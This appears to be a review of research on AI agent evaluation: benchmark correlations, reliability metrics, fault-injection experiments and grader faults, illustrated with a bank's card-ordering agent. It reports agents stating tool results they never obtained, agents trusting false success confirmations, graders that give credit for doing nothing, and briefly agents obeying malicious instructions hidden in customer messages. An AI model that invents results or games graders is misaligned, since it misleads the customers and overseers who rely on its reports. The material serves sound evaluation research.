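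Comparing two methods by correlation can be misleading when their agents span different ranges of ability. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) predicted agents' full scores on four versions of SWE-bench from a tenth of each benchmark's own tasks. Their average rank correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.81 for *PACE*, but their average error was slightly larger, at 4.1 points compared with 3.8. The most likely reason is that their agents, up to 70 public entries per benchmark, vary much more in ability than those in *PACE*, and an error of four points rarely changes the order of agents that are 20 points apart.

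Old benchmarks make the range problem worse. Most models in *APTBench* score between 80 and 90 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, which leaves little variation for predicting other scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found its 90% factor in the same sort of test, but among models that weren't all near the top, so age alone isn't the problem. *PACE* also includes MMLU, but it can pick out the individual questions that still separate models. A bank that consults a general benchmark should therefore first check whether the agents on its shortlist get clearly different scores.

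Different scaffolds explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Qin and colleagues took the scores for each agent benchmark from the same scaffold where they could, although developers reported the scores themselves. Scaffolds could matter more for Exgentic, whose conclusion is about agent designs. In *AlphaEval*, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 11 points. If different agents benefit from different scaffolds, and the benefit varies between benchmarks, rankings of whole systems will agree less than rankings of models.

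The evidence favours the common factor for finished models that differ widely in ability. It gives much less support for using a general score to choose between models of similar ability, and the factor may not extend to every quality that a bank needs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four agent-safety benchmarks ranked 12 models and found that the rankings agreed no better than random ones would. Twelve models is again a very small sample, but a bank can't assume that the most capable agent is also the least likely to obey a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message.

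### A specialised test that failed to carry over

A test built for one trade doesn't necessarily predict results better. AssetOpsBench tests agents on industrial maintenance jobs, such as diagnosing a faulty chiller or writing a work order. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used it. Of 149 registered teams, 24 produced a valid score and 11 completed both parts.

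In the planning track, teams could change the system's prompts for dividing up a job. In the execution track, the plan stayed fixed and teams changed how the system carried it out, for example by adding a fallback for failed steps. Every team had to use LLaMA-3-70B. The teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios and resubmit up to 50 times. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios with types of equipment that hadn't appeared before.

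| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The public planning scores predicted the order of the teams fairly well but were 11 points too high. For execution, the average score hardly changed, but the order did. The public leader fell from 73% to 45%, while two teams rose from 45% to 64%.

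On 11 scenarios, these swings amount to three scenarios down and two up. A system with a true success rate of 55% would usually solve between three and nine of the 11, so chance alone could produce most of the swings. Ties add to the uncertainty, since the 13 teams had only five different scores among them. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. The later *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which has the same lead author, gives a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the execution result only suggestive.

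The interval is consistent with a strong true relationship, because noise weakens the correlation here as it does in Schultzberg's example. Chance adds an error of up to 15 points to each score. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and were in the same order on both sets, the expected correlation could be as low as 0.31, which is well inside the interval.

The fixed model also removed the differences in general ability that raise correlations on public leaderboards, so teams could differ only in their prompts and workflows. A bank team that revises its agent without changing the model is in a similar position, and small gains on one set of cases may easily fail to appear on another. The hidden test also used new equipment. A bank could run a comparable test by tuning an agent on lost cards and then judging it on disputed payments.

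The competition's scoring formula also had a fault. It was supposed to give 10% of the weight to a measure of how closely an answer matched the expected meaning, but that measure ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it added almost nothing to the final score. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues recalculated the ranking with 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. A bank that combines several measures in one score should run the same check before it picks a winner.

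### Ranking agents by how well their ranks hold up

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes a different aim for agent rankings. Its authors want leaderboards to favour predictive validity, by which they mean the correlation between agents' ranks on familiar cases and their ranks on new ones. They suggest three ways to obtain new cases:

- Hold back a random part of the benchmark that has the same mix of cases. Failure here is a serious warning, but success shows little.
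- Hold back a whole type of case. An agent's rank on chillers should predict its rank on hydraulic pumps.
- Alter the wording while keeping the task the same, for example by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details.

A bank could do all three with its own test suite at little cost. For the second, it might rank agents on tasks about lost and stolen cards, then check whether the ranking holds on tasks about cards that never arrived.

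The proposal also includes a score for each agent c:

PV(c) = α·(average score) − β·(spread of its ranks on new cases) − γ·(spread of its scores across scenarios).

The first spread is a standard deviation, and the second is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues have not yet set the weights α, β and γ. They intend to choose values that make the resulting ranking agree as closely as possible with rankings on new types of case and altered wording.

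The formula has a problem when tasks are scored only as pass or fail. The interquartile range is then 1 for an agent that passes half its tasks and 0 for one that passes a fifth, so the better agent gets the larger penalty. The formula also mixes scores with rank positions, which have different units. The fitted weights would have to correct for that, and weights fitted on a benchmark with ten agents might not suit one with 50.

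Unusually, the proposal comes with conditions for its own defeat. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues promise to publish their position as refuted if a controlled experiment fails to show the following:

1. Ranks on familiar and new cases correlate below 0.85 for at least two of the three kinds of new case.
2. The top three agents drop out of the top five on new cases in at least 10% of random splits.
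3. Agents with higher average scores tend to have less stable results on new cases, with a correlation above 0.2.
4. The top ten under the new score and the top ten under the plain average overlap by less than 0.85, measured as the agents on both lists divided by the agents on either.

The promise is welcome, but two of these conditions are too easy to meet. Noise can push the correlation in the first below 0.85 even when the true order stays the same, as the competition's 11 scenarios show. Replacing just one agent in the top ten meets the fourth, because it lowers the overlap to 9/11, or 0.82. The third is a more serious test because the score's design does not make it likely to be met. No one has run the full experiment yet. The position rests on earlier benchmarks and 14 studies that extended AssetOpsBench, and those studies share an institutional setting.

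### The same trend at different levels

Two tests can rank models in the same order while giving very different success rates. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Scores on both tests have risen steeply. The best score on the exam was 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025, and the best on the index was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025.

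A prediction in 2025 that models with better exam results would also do better freelance work would have been correct. But using the exam score of 74.2% to predict the success rate in freelance work would have given an error of 33 points.

The curves behind the Epoch AI index show how both can be true. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score at every level of general capability. In its simplest form, the curve is

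expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))),

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness. Take two invented tests with a steepness of 0.1 and difficulties of 160 and 174. A model with a capability of 150 would score 27% on the easier test and 8% on the harder one, and a model at 170 would score 73% and 40%. The tests always rank models the same way, although their scores are never equal.

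A bank could use such a curve to predict a model's score on the bank's own suite from a general score, but it would first have to run several models on the suite to find the suite's difficulty and the curve's steepness. These predictions may still be less accurate for success rates than for rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which predicts full results on eight agent benchmarks from selected tasks, found that rankings stayed predictable under conditions where score predictions became much worse.

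In all these studies, researchers predict a score on another test. Tests tend to share features that live work lacks, such as a complete request, tools that respond and a clear end point. A model that handles those features well will score higher on many tests, which raises the correlations between them without necessarily helping customers. Zhu similarly cautions that agreement within a leaderboard doesn't establish whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks. If a public benchmark had a correlation of 0.8 with a bank's own test suite, the bank could save on testing, but it still wouldn't know how many customers would get their cards.

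## Experiments with repeated runs, broken tools and traced errors

Researchers can also repeat a task, reword the request, make a tool fail or feed the agent a false result, while keeping everything else the same. Unlike correlations between leaderboards, these experiments can show why an agent fails, at least for the failures that researchers thought to create.

### Twelve measures of reliability

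Rabanser and colleagues turned their four dimensions of reliability into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified.

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
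|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across repeats of a task |
| | Action mix | The kinds of action in each repeat |
| | Action order | The sequence of those actions |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without failing tools |
| | Environment | Accuracy with the usual and with altered data formats and tool names |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on original and reworded requests |
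| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence and result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Runs that keep the rules and runs that break one |
| | Harm severity | How serious the breaches are |

Rabanser and colleagues ran each model on every task five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where they could, so most of the remaining variation came from causes such as server load. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each request, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, software between the agent and its tools made calls fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the record for broken rules.

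Outcome consistency for a task with an observed success rate p is

(2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five runs can't split evenly, so an agent with a true success rate of 50% will average 0.2 instead of 0.

Fault robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults.

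An agent that drops from 80% to 76% and one that drops from 20% to 19% both score 0.95, because the measure reflects only the proportional loss. The other two robustness measures have the same form.

To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort tasks into groups by stated confidence and calculate

1 − Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|.

Suppose the bank's agent is 90% confident in 60 cases and gets 80% of them right, and is 70% confident in 40 cases and gets 50% of them right. The score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20), or 0.86.

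The safety score is

1 − (share of runs that break a rule) × (average severity of those breaches),

where a minor breach counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. If five runs in 100 break a rule, four of them in minor ways and one seriously, the average severity is 0.4 and the score is 0.98. This looks excellent, but a bank with 10,000 requests a month would have about 100 serious breaches. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

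### What improved and what didn't

Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, all four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The study doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

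The contrast is partly due to the scales. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and had little room to improve, because the least accurate agent already scores 0.92, having little accuracy to lose. The separate measures are more informative than the overall score.

Rewording a request often reduced performance more than a failing tool did. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness, but only two did for prompt robustness, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. A person would easily understand the reworded requests, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" However, the experimenters relied on GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and describe no human check, so some of the loss may come from rewordings that dropped a detail.

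Calibration improved clearly in recent models, and scores in the tracker range from 0.36 to 0.93. Discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Its scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, and the most accurate agent has the lowest score. A bank that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to staff needs discrimination more than calibration. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every case and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help staff find the 20% it gets wrong.

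Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Comparisons involving reasoning models are less controlled, because users can't set their temperature and they ran at their default settings. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their most common breach on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

Princeton University's *Key Findings* adds that the same agent can have very different reliability scores on the two benchmarks. This supports testing an agent on the job it will do, because reliability scores from web research may not carry over to customer service any better than accuracy scores do.

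### How many faults reached the agents?

The good results for fault handling may be due more to the test's design than to the agents. According to the published pseudocode, the software that makes a call fail also retries it up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The probability that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105. At a fault rate of 20%, the agent would therefore see a fault on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105).

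The chance of seeing no fault in a run of ten calls is 0.979¹⁰, or 81%. An agent that failed every time it saw a fault would still keep about 81% of its accuracy, and 0.81 is the lowest fault score in the tracker. According to the accompanying text, the agent itself did the retrying, so the real experiment may have been harsher than the pseudocode. Even so, nine in ten of the injected faults were explicit errors, such as timeouts or server failure messages, which are the easiest faults to notice.

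In *ReliabilityBench*, the agent receives the error directly. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and checks the final state of each. It runs each task twice at every combination of three levels of rewording and two levels of tool failure, using two agent designs with each of two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Another 320 runs use one type of fault at a time, bringing the total to 1,280.

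Rewording again had a clear effect. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, agents passed 155 of 160 runs on the original requests and 141 of 160 on the most heavily reworded ones, some of which added irrelevant details or corrected themselves halfway. The effects of different faults are much less certain:

| Type of fault | Runs passed, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 |
| Incomplete responses | 78 |
| A mixture | 77 |
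| Rate limits (the tool refuses because of too many calls) | 75 |

*ReliabilityBench* concludes that rate limits do the most harm and that mixed faults partly cancel out, but both conclusions rest on differences of two to four runs. The explanation for rate limits is at least plausible, since some agents gave up instead of waiting and trying again. The simpler ReAct design recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the Reflexion design from 35 of 52, a difference that could also be due to chance.

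The paper advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. It has no production data to support this estimate, and its own lowest result, with rewording and faults combined, was 84%.

### Is reliability just capability?

As long as agents sometimes fail, accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that may fail on any task from one that always fails on the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeded would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence and be right. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep making harder tests.

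The objection still leaves room for outcome consistency to vary among agents with the same average accuracy a. Under the consistency formula, the score ranges from (2a − 1)², for an agent that has the same probability of success on every task, to 1, for a purely selective agent, which always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
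|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1.00 |

An accuracy of 80% is compatible with almost any level of consistency, while an accuracy of 99% nearly determines it. In the tracker, two agents with about 50% accuracy have outcome consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67. A high consistency score alone does not show that an agent is good, since the agent with 17% accuracy scores 0.80 by failing consistently.

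Across all 15 agents, reliability mostly rises with capability, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 between the tracker's accuracy and overall reliability scores. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, since the Brier score of an agent that always claims complete confidence equals its accuracy. But a buyer who knew only the accuracy scores would have picked out the more reliable agents fairly well, at least in a group this varied.

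The objection is weaker for robustness and safety. An agent that handles every tidy request correctly may still fail on untidy ones, which the test didn't include. An agent could also score 100% on τ-bench while breaking rules that the grader doesn't check. More capable models tend to do better on measures of robustness and safety too, but a bank still has to test for both.

### Longer tasks

Most of these tasks are short. *Beyond pass@1* covers longer ones, with 23,392 runs by ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in three fields. The tasks are sorted by how long each would take a person. Every model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds. With the simpler scaffold, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

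| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all fields | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The fall is steep in software and almost absent in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The number of steps an agent has to take may therefore be a better guide than human time. The test may also have contributed to the fall, because it stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, and long tasks are more likely to exceed that limit.

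*Beyond pass@1* argues that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors multiplied. For Qwen3 30B, it raises the success rate on short tasks to the fourth power, which predicts 33% success on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. The observed rate was 22%. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. The test is also rough, because an average over unequal tasks shouldn't be raised to a power.

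The paper also reports that rankings on short and very long tasks "diverge substantially", but the rank correlation calculated from its own figures is about 0.81. Short tasks therefore predicted the order of these models fairly well. They predicted success rates on very long tasks poorly, because the drop ranged from 11 points for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Mistral Nemo. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on short tasks, by a margin that could be due to chance, but lost 28 points on very long ones. A bank that tests its agent on single requests should be wary of relying on the result for a job with many more steps.

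The second scaffold gave agents a memory for notes, but the memory helped none of the ten models on long tasks. Writing and rereading notes probably used up steps and space that the agents needed for the work.

### One wrong argument

End-to-end scores show that an agent failed, but not how an error affected later steps in the run. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) introduced a single error and traced its effects. The agents answered requests using simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. When an agent made its first tool call, the test software changed one argument before the call ran, for example from London to Manchester. The altered call was still valid, so the tool returned a normal result for the wrong city. The agent couldn't stop the altered call, but it could notice that the result was for Manchester and call the tool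 again.

Gurram compared each altered run with an ordinary run of the same task by the same model, in 1,085 pairs across seven models. The share of wrong results rose from 52.4% in ordinary runs to 74.5% in altered runs, an increase of 22 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). In 286 pairs only the altered run was wrong, and in 47 only the ordinary run was. Results vary between runs even without interference, as the 47 pairs illustrate, so the 286 can't all be attributed to the altered argument.

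The damage was greater when the altered call ran and no call in the run was rejected as invalid. In those 376 pairs, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and the agent failed two-thirds of the tasks it had solved in the ordinary run. In 157 of the 286 pairs, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 135 of these the final answer contained values that the correct tool result didn't support. In the bank example, the agent would look up another customer's card and confidently describe it to the customer who asked.

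Gurram withdrew an earlier estimate that put the probability of an error spreading at about 0.62, and these figures replace it. The old method counted some errors as having spread only if the final answer was wrong, so part of its result was true by definition. The new figures cover only the case of one wrong argument in the first call, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind current ones.

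### How the grader changes the result

Gurram could measure this effect only because the grader could compute what the tools should have returned. The simulated tools, except for the shared calendar, always give the same result for the same input, so a program can work out the correct answer from the request. The grader checks which tools the agent called, which arguments the tools received, what changed in the records, and whether the values in the answer came from the correct results. A run must pass every check that applies to it.

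Other graders gave very different estimates for the same 1,085 pairs.

| Grader | Wrong, ordinary runs | Wrong, altered runs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the whole run | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 |
| Majority of three LLM judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| Word matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

The three judges compared each answer with a stored reference, but the references only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so a judge couldn't tell whether a reported temperature was right. If the judges had made errors at the same rates in both kinds of run, shrinking the effect from 22 points to 2.5 would mean that their sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1.11, compared with 1 for random guessing. Judges with proper reference answers might do much better.

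The program's accuracy is harder to establish. It disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. A check against the correct tool results supported the program in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. But the annotators had seen only the vague references, while the program uses the same tool results that were used in the check. Gurram also developed the program's rules while looking at some of the same data. Still, replaying the tools reproduced all 10,396 stored results, so the standard for a correct value is sound.

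Tailored tests can have this problem too. Gurram's task files included stored sequences of calls that were meant to be correct, but in 360 of 945 tasks these contradicted the request given to the agent. The cause was often trivial, such as a script that drew a new random date instead of reusing the one in the request. A bank that generates test cases with a script should read a sample of them before trusting the scores.

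### Invented tool results

An agent may also report a tool result without having called a tool. Gurram's rule flags a run when the log contains no tool output but the answer states a result or an action that could only have come from a tool. The rates ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model. An LLM judge that checked the same runs agreed with 96% of the rule's positive findings. The rule missed about a third of the cases that the judge flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

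The scaffold caused much of this. When a model's output contained both a tool call and a final answer, the scaffold ended the run without carrying out the call. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs where no tool ran, the model had written a tool call and then, without waiting for the result, the answer it expected. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this scaffold, compared with 93.5% with one that had a standard tool-calling interface. A team that sees invented results should therefore check its own software before replacing the model.

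Invented results can also make an agent look robust. The altered argument raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate by only 0.6 points, because the model executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, leaving almost nothing to corrupt. Its error rate was about 95% with or without interference. Any fault-tolerance score should be reported with the ordinary success rate and the number of executed calls.

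Gurram also tried a lightweight monitor that stops a run after repeated tool errors or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. It didn't help with the altered arguments, because those calls ran normally. In a separate trial with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the same model got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 expected if the monitor had chosen tasks at random.

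### Tools that return false information

More recent models also have trouble with errors that give no warning. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted false information in the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, each only on tasks it had already solved without a fault. In every case, the agent could in principle have found evidence against the false information before acting on it.

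| False information | Evidence against it | Runs that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| A return flight on too early a date | The outbound date in the same tool result | 149 of 149 |
| The wrong type of payment | The payment identifier in the same result | 89 of 150 |
| The wrong option for an ordered item | The shop's product record | 47 of 58 |
| "Success" for a flight change that never happened | The unchanged reservation | 101 of 141 |

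These results are far worse than the fault scores in the Princeton study, although the models are newer. This is because a false date looks like any other date, so the agent has no sign that something went wrong, as it would with a timeout.

The false report of success is the most relevant to the bank, because its ordering tool might confirm a replacement card that is never sent. He and colleagues found large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. DeepSeek V4 Pro saw no contrary evidence in any of its 30 runs and was misled every time.

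He and colleagues warn against assuming that the agent ignored the evidence in all 101 failures. In 57, the agent never saw the evidence. In 27, it saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the supposed change, and in 26 of those it then stopped endorsing the false claim. In the other 17, the agent saw the evidence first, and in 14 of these it still endorsed the claim at the end. A customer is misled in every case, but the remedies differ because an agent that doesn't look at the reservation needs a routine check, while one that looks and isn't convinced has a reasoning problem.

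Small interface details had a large effect. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation but kept the same models and faults, the number of runs with such a check fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number of misled runs rose from 76 to all 115. A fault test in someone else's scaffold may therefore reveal little about the bank's agent, and the bank would do better to run one with its own tools. It could also have the scaffold reread every order automatically, so that the check doesn't depend on the model.

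### From laboratory faults to real ones

None of these experiments compares its results with an agent's record in actual use. Rabanser and colleagues list known incidents that their measures could have warned of, but they made the list after the incidents and didn't test the agents involved. In a small comparison by Gurram, four OpenAI models invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. That comparison used a different kind of task, though, and didn't include altered arguments.

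Fault experiments also assume a pattern of failure. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, three attempts in a row fail less than 1% of the time, so an agent that simply retries will look excellent. In a real outage of 20 minutes, every attempt fails for every customer. The agent then needs to tell the customer that the order hasn't gone through and make sure someone follows up later, which a test with scattered faults hardly measures.

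An experiment measures how often an agent fails once a fault has occurred, but the experimenter decides how often faults occur. Suppose the bank's agent believes a false confirmation 72% of the time, the average in *SSCBench*. With 10,000 card orders a month, a tool that wrongly confirms one order in 100 would leave about 72 customers waiting for a card that isn't coming. A tool that wrongly confirms one in 10,000 would leave fewer than one customer a month waiting. The bank can count timeouts in its logs, but a false confirmation looks the same there as a true one. To learn how common false confirmations are, the bank has to compare the orders the tool confirmed with the cards that actually went out.

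## Checking tests against real people and corrected answers

A fault in a test can distort its scores undetected. For example, if the stored answer in a banking test breaks the bank's rules, an agent that follows those rules will fail, and its failure will look like any other. Researchers find such faults by replacing one part of the test with something more trustworthy, such as a corrected answer or a real person, and measuring how much the scores change.

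### Wrong answers in the airline tasks

τ-bench compares the database an agent leaves behind with the one that a stored answer would produce. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked these answers against the shop's and the airline's written policies. One shop answer exchanges an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. One airline answer gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wants neither, so an agent that correctly pays nothing gets zero. Other tasks are ambiguous, such as one that tells the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the account has several.

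A single wrong call in a stored answer can make a good agent fail. In Claude Sonnet 4's airline runs, each extra or missing call that changes a record cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Much of this result follows from how the runs are graded, since the grader checks the final records and the information given to the customer but not the lookups. Cuadron and colleagues take the result as evidence about where agents go wrong.

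According to this audit, 24 of the 50 airline tasks are faulty, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 in their reliability study. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives results for 13 agents on the clean tasks, and HAL has a second table for all 50.

| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Highest accuracy | 58.8% | 83.1% |
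| Lowest accuracy | 21.3% | 32.1% |
| Average calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Average discrimination | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Average outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |

If both tables cover the same agents, those agents passed 62% of the sound tasks and about a quarter of the faulty ones. The faulty tasks' wrong answers may not explain the whole difference, because the Princeton researchers removed those tasks instead of correcting them, and some may also have been hard. Without the faulty tasks, the gap between the best and worst agents widened from 38 points to 51, so the faults had hidden some of the differences between agents.

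Correcting the stored answers improved calibration, because an agent that handles a booking correctly and reports 95% confidence looks overconfident when the stored answer is wrong. Outcome consistency didn't change on average, probably because an agent that fails every time against a wrong answer still counts as perfectly consistent. When an agent repeatedly fails the same case, a team should therefore check the stored answer before concluding that the agent is at fault.

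Removing tasks also makes the results less precise. For an agent of average accuracy that gets the same result on every repeat, the margin of error grows from about 14 percentage points with 50 tasks to 19 with 26.

### Credit for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for designing and scoring tasks. It reports that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes and that SWE-bench Verified had too few software tests to catch wrong fixes. Such faults can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that scores 40% might have a true success rate of 20%. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

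The empty responses passed because some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids. The correct result in those cases is an unchanged database, and an agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged. If a bank forbids sending cards to recently added addresses, its test might include a customer who wants a card sent to an address she added last week. An agent that crashed at the start would pass that case too, unless the grader also required it to explain the refusal.

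In March 2026, the benchmark's maintainers released task sets that correct some of these faults. The sets are part of τ³-bench, a new version of the framework that Barres and colleagues introduced with τ²-Bench. The maintainers now mark the original τ-bench as outdated.

*Veritas* (2026), which tests the graders of agent benchmarks, examined 146 airline and banking tasks from the τ² framework. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and the grader can't distinguish a correct run from an idle one. (These are a different 24 from the tasks with wrong answers.) An idle agent could therefore score 48% on the airline tasks. The banking tasks that *Veritas* examined first appeared in the March release, so the corrected version apparently still gives credit for doing nothing.

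*Veritas* also made small changes to the reference actions to create near-misses, which a good grader should reject. On some tasks the grader rejected only about half of them, and only 89 of the 146 tasks fully passed these checks.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 did better on idle runs, which failed every task that *Veritas* could test. But on 22 of its 66 tasks, the reference solution failed the official tests in the environment that *Veritas* used. *Veritas* attributes these failures to the set-up rather than the tasks. A bank that runs a public benchmark on its own machines could easily mistake the same problem for a failure by the agent.

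Coding tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and that these tests may reject other valid fixes. The same benchmark can therefore pass some bad patches and fail some good ones, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### People in place of simulated customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that plays the customer in τ-bench, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, which could explain part of the difference.

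The researchers then replaced the simulator with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom played four customers. They had chosen the tasks by running GPT-4o with a simulated customer five times on each one and picking three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is therefore exactly 50%, which makes it easy to compare with the results from people.

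| Who played the customer | Success rate | Average gap from the simulated rate, by difficulty level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White US speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black US speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the two dialects remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The differences between countries could be due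 to chance.

A correct average can hide large errors on particular tasks. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy.

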